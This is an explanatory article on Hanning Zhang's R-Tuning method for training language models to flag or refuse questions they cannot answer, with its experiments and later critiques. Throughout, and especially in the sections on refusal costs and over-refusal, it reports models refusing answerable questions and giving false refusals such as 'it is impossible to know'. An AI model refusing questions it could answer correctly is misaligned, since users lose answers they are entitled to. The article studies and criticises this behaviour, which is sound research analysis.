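# Hanning Zhang's work on teaching language models to say "I don't know"

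## Who Hanning Zhang is and how R-Tuning works

Hanning Zhang is a machine-learning researcher and the first-named author of R-Tuning, a method for training a language model to mark the questions it cannot answer. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The text tends to read just as smoothly when it is false. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) blamed much of this problem on the way developers train models to answer questions. They put the training questions to the model and attach the words "I am unsure" to the ones it gets wrong, without adding new facts or looking anything up.

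According to his website, Hanning Zhang studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) from 2020 to 2024 and went on exchange to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2023. He worked as a research intern with Heng Ji, a professor at Illinois, on hallucination and alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend). In 2024 he began a master's degree at Illinois under Tong Zhang. By June 2026, Tong Zhang's research group, the ScaleML Lab, listed him among its alumni as a PhD student at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

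Hanning Zhang worked on R-Tuning as an undergraduate. He shares first authorship equally with Shizhe Diao and Yong Lin, and the six other authors include Heng Ji and Tong Zhang. The paper first appeared in November 2023 with a subtitle about teaching models to "refuse unknown questions". Most people know it by the subtitle of the conference version, Zhang, Diao and colleagues' *R-Tuning* (2024), which is *Instructing Large Language Models to Say 'I Don't Know'*. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at NAACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, and was one of six winners among 2,434 papers by Hanning Zhang's count. The authors presented it in Mexico City on 19 June in a recorded talk, *R-Tuning* (2024), and the Siebel School's *Tong Zhang* page gives the same date for the award. Hanning Zhang's views are on record mainly in jointly written papers like this one, so the credit for them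 belongs to the authors together.

### Why a model guesses

Developers build a question-answering model in stages. During pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This process also stores many facts in the weights, and the facts the model can recall without looking anything up are its parametric knowledge.

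Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model fresh from pre-training may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since either is a natural continuation of the text. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which is more training of the same kind on example questions paired with the answers they want. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training pushes it towards the ones that score well.

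Hallucination is the usual name for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Calibration is a separate matter. Wang and Scappatura (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models to say "I don't know"*, a course report from the Politecnico di Milano, define a well-calibrated model as one for which

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. A model that gets most questions wrong can still be well calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

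The R-Tuning paper builds on earlier studies suggesting that a model gains almost all of its knowledge in pre-training, while instruction tuning mostly teaches it the form of an answer. The people who write tuning examples don't tailor them to what a particular model has learned, so some of the questions fall outside its parametric knowledge. Ordinary tuning, which the paper calls "vanilla", pushes the model to produce the correct answer even to those questions. This is harmless practice in recall when the model already has the fact, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it teaches the model to guess when it doesn't. If none of the examples includes an admission of ignorance, the model also doesn't learn to give one.

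This argument predates the paper. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made it in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (the date is from Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder's report of the lecture, Schulman asked his audience to imagine a tuning example about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The right answer is *Solo*. If the model did not learn that fact in pre-training, the example teaches it to answer without knowing, even though the answer is true. As a partial fix, Schulman proposed including examples that express uncertainty. He thought these would teach the model how to hedge but not when, and he looked to reinforcement learning to teach it when.

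Goldberg restated the argument that same month, crediting Schulman, and noted that nobody can write "I don't know" into the right examples because nobody knows what the model knows. R-Tuning uses the model's own answers to decide which examples get the hedge, without reinforcement learning. This procedure is the paper's new contribution, since Schulman and Goldberg had already described the problem. The paper does not cite the lecture.

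Not everyone accepted the diagnosis. One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, models with only supervised tuning hallucinated less than both the untuned models and those that also went through reinforcement learning. (Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model.) Another objection was that if tuning adjusts all the weights, it may teach the model the missing fact, much as pre-training would, without teaching it a bad habit. In 2023 these arguments rested mostly on intuition, and direct experiments came later. The objection about missing facts is especially relevant to R-Tuning, because its main version keeps those facts in the training text.

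### The procedure, with two questions

The first version of the paper illustrates the method with two questions, one about the capital of China and the other about when Apple unveiled its M3 chip. Apple unveiled the chip on 30 October 2023, after the release of every model that Zhang and colleagues trained.

Before any tuning, the pre-trained model answers each training question once. It gives Beijing for the capital, which matches the answer in the dataset, so the question goes into the "certain" set, D₁. For the chip it gives 23 January 2020, which doesn't match, so that question goes into the "uncertain" set, D₀. For open questions, Zhang and colleagues check only whether the first few tokens of the output contain the correct answer, because they can't strictly control how the model phrases things. For multiple-choice questions, they use the option to which the model assigns the highest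 probability.

The next step is to rewrite the training data. Every example keeps its question and its *correct* answer, so the model's mistaken date is not included. A fixed prompt follows the answer, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then a verdict, which is "I am sure" for the Beijing example and "I am unsure" for the October 2023 example. The R-Tuning paper calls this padding because it adds to the original example without removing anything.

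Then the model trains on the padded examples in the usual way, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the text, T is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives to that token after seeing everything before it. The higher the probability on the right tokens, the lower the loss. Only the answer and the certainty words count towards it. The question serves as context, and the model gets no training in writing questions. The authors used three fairly small models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B (the numbers are billions of weights), and went through the data once.

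At test time the order is the same. The model answers a new question, the tester appends the fixed prompt and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence with "sure" or "unsure". The authors list this two-word choice as a limitation, since a number would tell the user more. For their evaluation, however, they combine the probability the model gives to "sure" with the probability of the answer itself into a single confidence score, which they can use to rank all the answers.

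The tuned model always answers, and "refusal" means that somebody reads "I am unsure" and discards the answer. The padded data also still train the model to produce the M3 date, a fact it did not have, so the forced answering that the paper blames for hallucination continues, now with a warning attached. During training, "I am unsure" only ever follows correct answers, but at test time it has to follow wrong ones. The model therefore has to learn when to express doubt from features of the question and from how unfamiliar the right answer is.

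### Two variants

R-Tuning-R leaves the certain questions alone and replaces the answers to the uncertain ones with an expression of ignorance. It removes the M3 date, for example, so the model learns to decline with a reply such as "The answer is unknown."

For variety, the authors borrowed sixteen such expressions from an earlier study of unanswerable questions. Only one of them, "I'm not sure", is about the speaker alone. Many of the others are claims about the state of human knowledge, such as "There is no scientific evidence" or "It is impossible to know." One of the paper's examples is the question of where Hippolyte Le Bas died, which was Paris. The vanilla model answered Lyon, and R-Tuning-R answered that it is impossible to know. The refusal is the safer reply, but it is also false, and a reader who believed it would stop looking for an answer that exists.

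Zhang and colleagues preferred padding for other reasons. Replacement discards correct answers that the model could have learned from. It also means the model can answer or admit ignorance but not both, so researchers can't rank its answers by confidence and see how the results change as the threshold moves.

R-Tuning-U keeps the padding and changes the sorting. (The U is for "unsupervised".) It does not compare the model's answer with the correct one. It asks the model the same question k = 10 times and measures how much the answers disagree. The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, is 0.7, high enough for an unsure model to wander. The measure is entropy:

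u = −Σ p(aⱼ | q) ln p(aⱼ | q),

where p(aⱼ | q) is the share of the ten replies to question q that gave the answer aⱼ, and the sum runs over the different answers.

Suppose that the ten replies split 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

u = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80.

Ten identical replies would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, about 2.30. Replies with no clear favourite can have lower entropy than replies with one. An even split between two answers gives ln 2, about 0.69, so it counts as less uncertain than the 7–2–1 split.

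R-Tuning-U ranks the whole training set by entropy and labels the more uncertain half unsure and the rest sure, so whether a question with an entropy of 0.80 gets "I am unsure" depends on the other questions. The authors consider it an advantage that this sorting needs no correct answers. The training text still needs them, because each example in both halves includes the correct answer before the label.

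### A wrong answer is not the same as ignorance

Everything in the method depends on the sorting, and the sorting does not observe knowledge. It observes one answer, or ten.

A model can be right by luck, which matters most for multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Before any tuning, OpenLLaMA-3B got about 21 per cent of the in-domain test questions right on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, which is no better than chance. If it did about as well on the training questions, which come from the same subjects, then its "certain" set consisted largely of lucky guesses, each with "I am sure" attached. R-Tuning-U's fixed split would also be a problem here, because it would label half of the questions sure however little the model knew.

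A model can also get a question wrong when it could have recalled the answer, since it gets only one attempt and a different wording might have produced the right response. Sometimes the question itself is faulty. When Wang and Scappatura rebuilt the training data with OpenLLaMA-3B, one of the examples marked "I am unsure" was a question about which country has Bonn as its capital, with Germany as the correct answer. Bonn stopped being a capital in 1990, so a wrong answer to that question is poor evidence that the model knows nothing about Bonn.

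The two ways of sorting questions disagree when a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Comparison with the correct answer marks the question unsure, while entropy marks it sure. The reverse can also happen, when a model's single answer is right but ten samples would vary. It isn't obvious which method better describes what the model knows, but confident mistakes are more dangerous for users, and only the comparison catches them.

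Besides checking answers and measuring uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues suggest a more rigorous test of a model's knowledge, which is to search the pre-training text for the people and things a question mentions. They put this off because it would take a lot of computing. The search would also test whether the training text contained the fact, which is slightly different from whether the model can recall it.

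## What the R-Tuning experiments showed

The three models that Zhang and colleagues trained, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, all date from 2023, so the scores show only what the training did to small models of that year. The problem has persisted in newer models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three recent reasoning models to state their confidence in their answers. The models stated a confidence below one half for fewer than 5 per cent of their answers, and they stated high confidence in most of their wrong answers.

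The R-Tuning experiments used nine datasets. In the single-task experiments, the researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on questions from the same dataset. ParaRel contains questions about simple facts, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice exam. The researchers divided each by subject area, using half of the areas for the training questions and the in-domain test and the other half for the out-of-domain test. The training sets were small, with 5,575 questions for ParaRel and 2,448 for MMLU.

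In the multi-task experiments, the researchers trained a model on a mixture of ParaRel, MMLU, WiCE, FEVER and HotpotQA. In WiCE and FEVER, the model judges whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and in HotpotQA it answers questions about documents it is given. The researchers held out HaluEval-QA as the out-of-domain test. The unanswerable questions came from FalseQA, NEC and SelfAware.

The main baseline was vanilla fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also tested the untuned model, first on all the questions and then on only those the R-Tuning model answered. They don't report the vanilla model's score on those questions alone. This makes the two fine-tuned models' accuracy hard to compare, because the vanilla model's score includes the hard questions that the R-Tuning model skipped.

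### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Average precision (AP) gets round this difficulty by counting every answer. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and goes down the list. After k answers, the precision P(k) is the share of those k that are right, and the recall R(k) is the share of all the right answers that have turned up so far. In its usual form,

AP = Σ [R(k) − R(k−1)] × P(k),

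where the sum runs over the whole list and R(0) = 0. Recall rises only at a right answer, so AP is the average precision at the places where the right answers stand.

Suppose a model gives five answers and three are right. If the order is right, right, wrong, right, wrong, the three precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and AP is about 0.92. If both wrong answers come first, the precisions are 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and AP is about 0.48. Accuracy is 60 per cent in both cases.

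AP also rises with accuracy, so a model can raise its AP by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at judging its answers. This makes two models harder to compare. If confidence is random, the expected AP equals the share of right answers, as *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on film editing, confirms with a few lines of code. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) works out how precision depends on the ratio of positive to negative cases.

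In the single-task experiments, R-Tuning had a higher AP than vanilla fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. Its largest lead was on in-domain MMLU at 13B, where it scored 68.87 against 51.93 (AP is multiplied by 100). At the same size, it led by 13 points on out-of-domain ParaRel and by 10 on out-of-domain MMLU. Its other leads were all smaller than 2.5 points. The larger of its two losses was on out-of-domain ParaRel at 7B, where it scored 74.61 against 78.08.

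The large gaps at 13B are partly due to the vanilla model's poor AP scores. On in-domain MMLU, its AP fell from 58.16 at 7B to 51.93 at 13B, although its accuracy rose from 33 to 43 per cent. Ranking its answers at random would have given the 13B model an AP of about 43, so it beat chance by only nine points, compared with 25 for the 7B model. Zhang and colleagues infer that vanilla fine-tuning can leave a model with miscalibrated confidence and that R-Tuning avoids the problem. They may be right, and AP drops similarly on out-of-domain ParaRel. But the tables give one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so a single unlucky run could also explain the result.

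Zhang and colleagues also use more information to rank R-Tuning's answers. They rank vanilla answers by the probability of the answer alone, and R-Tuning answers by a weighted mix of that probability and the probability of "sure". The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the new training data from the benefit of asking a second question.

### Is refusal a "meta-skill"?

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a meta-skill, meaning a general ability that doesn't depend on the task and grows when a model trains on several tasks at once. R-Tuning has the higher multi-task average at every model size: 61.09 against 58.24 at 3B, 69.11 against 68.94 at 7B, and 76.03 against 71.71 at 13B. It also scores higher at every size on HaluEval-QA, which was not used in training, with 80.36 against 75.73 at 13B.

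R-Tuning beats the baselines on average but not on every dataset, although the paper describes it as one that "consistently outperforms" them. It trails in 6 of the 18 pairings of dataset and model size, including MMLU at all three sizes. At 7B, the MMLU gap is almost ten points (54.19 against 63.88).

Much of the average advantage comes from HotpotQA, where R-Tuning leads by 10 to 16 points. Without it, the vanilla 7B model would have the higher average, at about 74.3 to R-Tuning's 71.4. HotpotQA is also an odd test of whether a model recognises what it doesn't know, because each question comes with the documents that contain the answer. A model that gets such a question wrong has probably misread something. The same is true of WiCE, FEVER and HaluEval-QA, which all supply a text. HaluEval-QA may also be fairly familiar to a model trained on HotpotQA. The paper's sample question from each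 dataset asks the model to compare two named things, two tennis players in one and two magazines in the other.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the training questions to a different model, GPT-3.5-turbo, five times each and measured how much its answers varied. In 13 of 15 cases, the answers varied more on the questions that the smaller model had got wrong. The researchers present this as support for how they sorted the questions, because it shows that the "uncertain" ones are harder in general. It also weakens the idea that the labels reflect gaps specific to one model. R-Tuning could raise AP by teaching a model to recognise generally hard questions, without teaching it to recognise its own gaps.

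The HaluEval-QA result is still evidence that something carries over to a new dataset. It doesn't show whether training on a mixture of tasks made the skill stronger, because the paper reports no HaluEval-QA results for models trained on a single dataset.

### Questions that have no answer

The most striking results come from the unanswerable questions. FalseQA contains questions with a false premise, such as why mice can catch cats. NEC contains questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. The 13B R-Tuning model refused 95.90 per cent of the FalseQA questions, against 6.00 per cent for the vanilla model and 24.10 per cent for the untuned one. On NEC it refused 98.17 per cent, against 2.36 per cent for the vanilla model. The baselines refused less often even though their prompts mentioned that they could refuse.

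The R-Tuning tests used only the unanswerable questions from FalseQA, NEC and SelfAware, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. All three datasets also contain answerable questions that could have served as controls. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FalseQA, matches each of its 2,365 false-premise questions with a true-premise question that differs as little as possible, so that a model can't succeed by recognising the style of trick questions. For example, one question asks for a piece of software developed by Edison, and its counterpart asks for one developed by Bill Gates. NEC, from *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has 2,078 questions about invented things and 2,072 about real ones.

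On Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 refused 65.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 12.1 per cent of the answerable ones, and the 53-point difference measures how well it told them apart. The R-Tuning paper reports only the refusal rate on unanswerable questions. There is reason to think the rate on answerable questions would be high. R-Tuning-R, the variant that replaces answers with expressions of ignorance, refused 99.07 per cent of FalseQA at 13B, but in the single-task experiments it also refused about 70 per cent of the out-of-domain ParaRel questions, all of which have answers.

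Questions with false premises are a doubtful test of ignorance. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3 would compare the size of tigers' eggs and chickens' eggs, yet correctly said that tigers don't lay eggs when asked directly. They concluded that models often have the knowledge to reject such questions but need examples to use it. The best reply corrects the premise, which "I am unsure" does not do. After training on FalseQA and some general questions, their model recognised 86.7 per cent of the false-premise questions and wrongly objected to only 1.4 per cent of the general ones.

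### Calibration

AP depends only on the order of the answers, so a model could halve all its confidence scores without changing it. Calibration concerns the scores themselves. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used to show that modern networks are often overconfident. The tester sorts n answers into bins by confidence, for example from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and calculates

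ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.8 and 60 per cent of its answers are right, its gap is 0.2. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

The paper reports ECE only for R-Tuning-U, the variant that sorts the training questions by how much repeated answers disagree. It compares R-Tuning-U with a vanilla model that answers each test question ten times. The vanilla model's reply is its most common answer, and its confidence is the share of the ten samples that gave that answer. R-Tuning-U has the lower ECE and the higher AP in all 12 comparisons, and it doesn't need ten samples per test question. The widest ECE gap is on in-domain ParaRel at 3B (0.018 against 0.255), and the narrowest is on in-domain MMLU, also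 at 3B (0.212 against 0.246).

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that agreement between samples was better calibrated in a newer model than either a stated probability or the model's own true-or-false check of its answer. Agreement did less well in the R-Tuning experiments, where the vanilla model's ordinary answer probability gave a higher AP in 8 of 12 cases. The R-Tuning paper reports no ECE for that probability. The evidence therefore shows that R-Tuning-U beat one way of measuring confidence, but not that it is better calibrated in general.

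The result surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected measuring uncertainty on the test question itself to work better than learning about it from other questions. Accuracy mostly rose too, for example from 40.77 to 48.40 per cent on out-of-domain ParaRel with the 13B model. They hypothesize that for the model to predict "sure" or "unsure" at the end of an example, training has to adjust its hidden states (the internal numbers it computes on the way to each token) to carry information about confidence. This may also help the model with easier questions.

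They did not examine the hidden states. In one follow-up, they used R-Tuning-U to score its own answers and the vanilla model's. It gave its own answers a higher average probability of "sure" every time, but the differences ranged from 0.01 to 1.76 percentage points. They also concluded that refusal is an "emergent" ability, one that appears as models grow, because the differences become clearer with size. In the ParaRel averages, however, the difference is largest at 7B, and the 3B model already refused 87 per cent of FalseQA questions.

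The low ECE may also arise because confidence and accuracy both tend to be near 50 per cent, though this is only a conjecture and the paper does not raise it. R-Tuning-U always labels half of its training questions "sure", so a model that learned only this proportion would give "sure" a probability of about 50 per cent for every question. In the tests, the average probability was between 43 and 64 per cent. Accuracy was between 38 and 71 per cent in 10 of the 12 settings, so confidence near the middle of the scale could not be far from it on average. The two exceptions are the MMLU tests at 3B, where accuracy was about 23 and 25 per cent, and these have the two highest calibration errors.

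Matta and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both describe how a model that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, even though that confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. R-Tuning-U's confidence does distinguish them, since its AP on in-domain ParaRel is above 93, far higher than its accuracy. The split of the training questions could still have helped with the general level of confidence. Training with 30 or 70 per cent of the questions labelled "sure" would show whether that level moves.

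### What refusing costs

The accuracy of a model that may refuse means little without its answer rate, the share of questions that it chooses to answer. The paper gives both for R-Tuning-R. On in-domain ParaRel, the 13B model answered 44.00 per cent of the questions and got 87.06 per cent of those right. Out of 100 questions, that makes

100 × 0.4400 × 0.8706 ≈ 38 right answers,

about 6 wrong ones and 56 refusals. The vanilla model answered all 100 and got about 67 right and 33 wrong. The same calculation for other settings gives the following counts, which don't always add up to 100 because of rounding.

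| Test, per 100 questions | R-Tuning-R: right | wrong | refused | Vanilla: right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel in-domain, 13B | 38 | 6 | 56 | 67 | 33 |
| ParaRel out-of-domain, 13B | 23 | 7 | 70 | 42 | 58 |
| MMLU in-domain, 13B | 24 | 18 | 57 | 43 | 57 |
| MMLU in-domain, 7B | 4 | 5 | 90 | 33 | 67 |

On in-domain ParaRel, refusing removed about 28 wrong answers and about 28 right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are almost equally useful, and refusing helps only when wrong answers do more harm than that. Out of domain, the tradeoff was much better, with 51 fewer wrong answers and 19 fewer right ones.

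In the most extreme case, the 7B model answered only 9.56 per cent of the in-domain MMLU questions and still got more than half of those wrong. A user would get little out of such a model, though its caution had some justification, since the untuned model scored 27 per cent on the same test, barely above chance.

On in-domain ParaRel, the 13B R-Tuning-R model mostly refused questions that the untuned model got wrong. The untuned model got 79 per cent of the answered questions right and, by subtraction, only about 12 per cent of the refused ones. The refusals look worse when compared with the results of the vanilla model, which had ordinary fine-tuning. Of every 100 questions, the vanilla model got about 67 right, while R-Tuning-R answered 44 and refused 56. Even if the vanilla model got all 44 of those right, it also correctly answered at least 22 of the 56 that R-Tuning-R refused. R-Tuning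 sorts the training questions before any tuning, when the model still fails many that it could get right afterwards, and R-Tuning-R then learns to refuse questions of that kind.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and answer rate with what they call min-loss training. A second stage of training moves the model towards either the correct answer or the word "unknown", whichever already has the lower loss. On in-domain ParaRel at 13B, this improved both figures slightly, to an answer rate of 48.33 per cent and an accuracy of 88.00 per cent. Out of domain, the answer rate rose from 30.16 to 55.75 per cent, but accuracy fell from 76.13 to 60.42 per cent. They conclude that a model that answers more questions will inevitably make more mistakes, and that no method of fine-tuning can give both high accuracy and a high answer rate, because the model's knowledge is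 limited.

This remark is in an appendix. The paper's limitations section lists only the two-word verdict and the lack of a more rigorous check on what the model knows. It doesn't mention the right answers lost when the model refuses to answer, or the missing control questions.

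## How later research tested and revised R-Tuning

Between 2024 and late 2026, the main criticism of this kind of training became that models refused questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Other researchers tested the explanation of hallucination behind the method, and several taught refusal with rewards instead of labelled examples. Most of them used the name R-Tuning for something close to R-Tuning-R, the variant that replaces the answers to unknown questions with an admission that the model doesn't know. Not all of their criticisms therefore apply to the main version.

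### Over-refusal and two attempts to reduce it

Over-refusal means refusing questions the model could have answered correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute it to two faults in the training data.

One problem, called static conflict, arises when training pushes a model in opposite directions on questions that it represents almost identically. For example, a model may correctly name the city where Chicago O'Hare airport is, but get the same question wrong for Chicago Rockford airport. The training data then keeps the answer to the O'Hare question and uses "I don't know" for the Rockford question. Because the two questions look so similar inside the model, it may learn to refuse both.

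The other fault, dynamic conflict, is that labels become outdated during training. This happens to R-Tuning-R's labels when training brings out answers that the model failed to give at first. To see how common this is, Zhu, Ma and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered confidently and correctly, then retested it. The probability it gave the right option rose for 69 per cent of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below one half.

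This figure counts any rise, however small, so far fewer questions may have become answerable. The extended version of the paper, *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), reports a share of 63 to 69 per cent for MMLU but only 12 to 23 per cent for the open trivia questions in TriviaQA. Stale labels seem to matter less for TriviaQA, although its measure (right answers out of ten attempts) misses slight changes.

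Their remedy, CRaFT, uses the same trial training to discard unknown questions on which the model is improving. From the rest, it keeps the known questions that the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones that it answers least consistently, which leaves a gap in consistency between the two groups.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, choose examples by their gradients. An example's gradient shows how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, and so which way training on that example would move the model. The influence of example a on example b is

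I(a, b) = η ⟨∇L(a), ∇L(b)⟩,

where η is the size of the training step, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and the brackets multiply the two gradients together entry by entry and add up the results. A positive value means that training on a also lowers the loss on b. GRAIT keeps the "I don't know" examples that best teach refusal of other unknown questions. It then gives more weight to those that do this without also teaching refusal of known ones.

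The table gives the results on MMLU per 100 questions. The baseline in both studies replaces the answers to unknown questions, as R-Tuning-R does.

| MMLU | Llama 2 7B: right | wrong | refused | Llama 3 8B: right | wrong | refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.6 | 52.8 | 1.6 | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 |
| Baseline | 44.5 | 39.6 | 15.9 | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 |
| CRaFT | 43.9 | 36.4 | 19.7 | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 |
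| GRAIT | 43.5 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |

Both remedies reduced wrong answers by refusing more often. With Llama 3, CRaFT gave 12 fewer wrong answers than the baseline, but also almost 11 fewer right ones. CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the baseline in seven of its eight tests, and GRAIT did so in all eight. GRAIT did much better with Llama 2, where it gave 12.5 fewer wrong answers and only one fewer right one.

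Zhu, Ma and colleagues count CRaFT's result as a clear improvement because of the score they use, which works out as

THS = R − W × (R₀ / W₀),

where R and W are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and R₀ and W₀ are the percentages before it. A model that refused questions at random would score zero. Llama 3 started with about two right answers for every wrong one, so each wrong answer cancels two right ones. On this score CRaFT gets 34 and the baseline 20. If a wrong answer cancelled only one right answer, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3.

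How much a model refuses also depends on details that have little to do with the method. Both studies trained their refusing models on four refusals for every ordinary answer, although Llama 3 gets about two thirds of MMLU questions right. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the baseline version of Llama 3 refused 57 per cent of questions when Zhu, Ma and colleagues trained all its weights, but none when Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. They conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated, because the examples that best teach a model to refuse unknown questions also tend to teach it to refuse known ones.

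A defender of R-Tuning could reply that neither study tested the main version. That version keeps every correct answer in the training data and always answers, so users can decide how much doubt to accept, for example by discarding only the answers with the lowest probability of "sure".

Junwei Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the main version of R-Tuning in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). Junwei Zhang was not one of the R-Tuning authors. To compare methods at equal answer rates, the team took the untrained model, measured how much its repeated answers differed in meaning, and withheld the most uncertain answers until it answered as many questions as the R-Tuning model. On average, 23.6 per cent of the answers given with this method were wrong, compared with 29.0 per cent for R-Tuning, and its error rate was lower in all nine combinations of three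 models and three sets of factual questions.

This result favours measuring uncertainty on the test question itself, although doing so requires sampling several answers per question. The R-Tuning authors had expected the same before their own experiments suggested the opposite. The result doesn't settle the threshold question, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues treated every "I am unsure" as a refusal and did not rank the answers by the probability of "sure". R-Tuning also changes the answers themselves, so some of the extra errors may come from worse answers rather than worse judgement.

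### Where the guessing comes from

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up. The researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question with ten different prompts, recording its most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown only if the right answer never appeared. They then trained the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

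The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. The effect was largest when the training set contained only unknown facts. After 50 passes through it, the model got 55.8 per cent of the test questions in its best-known category right, compared with 95.6 per cent when training stopped early.

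This confirms that unknown facts can do harm, but it also shows that the harm depends on how long the model is trained. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training once accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. R-Tuning used only one pass. Models learn at different speeds, so the numbers of passes aren't strictly comparable, but the unknown facts may have done little damage to R-Tuning's vanilla baseline. Gekhman and colleagues also gave their model no option to refuse. Their experiment shows that the model became worse at recalling what it knew, which is different from learning a habit of guessing.

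In these results, PaLM 2-S never produced the right answer to 36 per cent of the questions, and it produced the right answer to another 17 per cent only in the random samples. R-Tuning, which tries each question once, would label both groups unsure, so at least about a third of its "unsure" examples would involve facts that the model could sometimes recall.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about guessing. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without letting it look anything up. Before they trained it, it got 32 per cent right and 53 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, it declined nothing, and got 25 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. Zhang and colleagues would have predicted this. However, the training examples contained unfamiliar facts and no admissions of ignorance, and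 the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, place the origin of the problem earlier, in pre-training. They prove that a well-trained model will make some false statements even if its training text contains none. The proof turns the model into a judge of truth, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv is the judge's error rate on an even mixture of true and false statements, then

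err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration. Birthdays make this concrete. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and nothing about a name reveals the date. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

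The bound applies to a model fresh from pre-training, and developers could still teach it to decline. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess after later training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to those 40 and 70 on average if it guesses. R-Tuning changes the training examples but not this incentive, so a developer who wanted to rank high on such a test would have a reason not to use it. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests to stop penalising uncertainty, and they doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would be enough.

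### Does refusal carry over to new questions?

Zhang and colleagues described refusal as a general skill that transfers between tasks. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) did not test R-Tuning, but its results give reason to doubt that refusal is a single skill. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others leave out essential information, such as a question about how much of a drug to give a dog that includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

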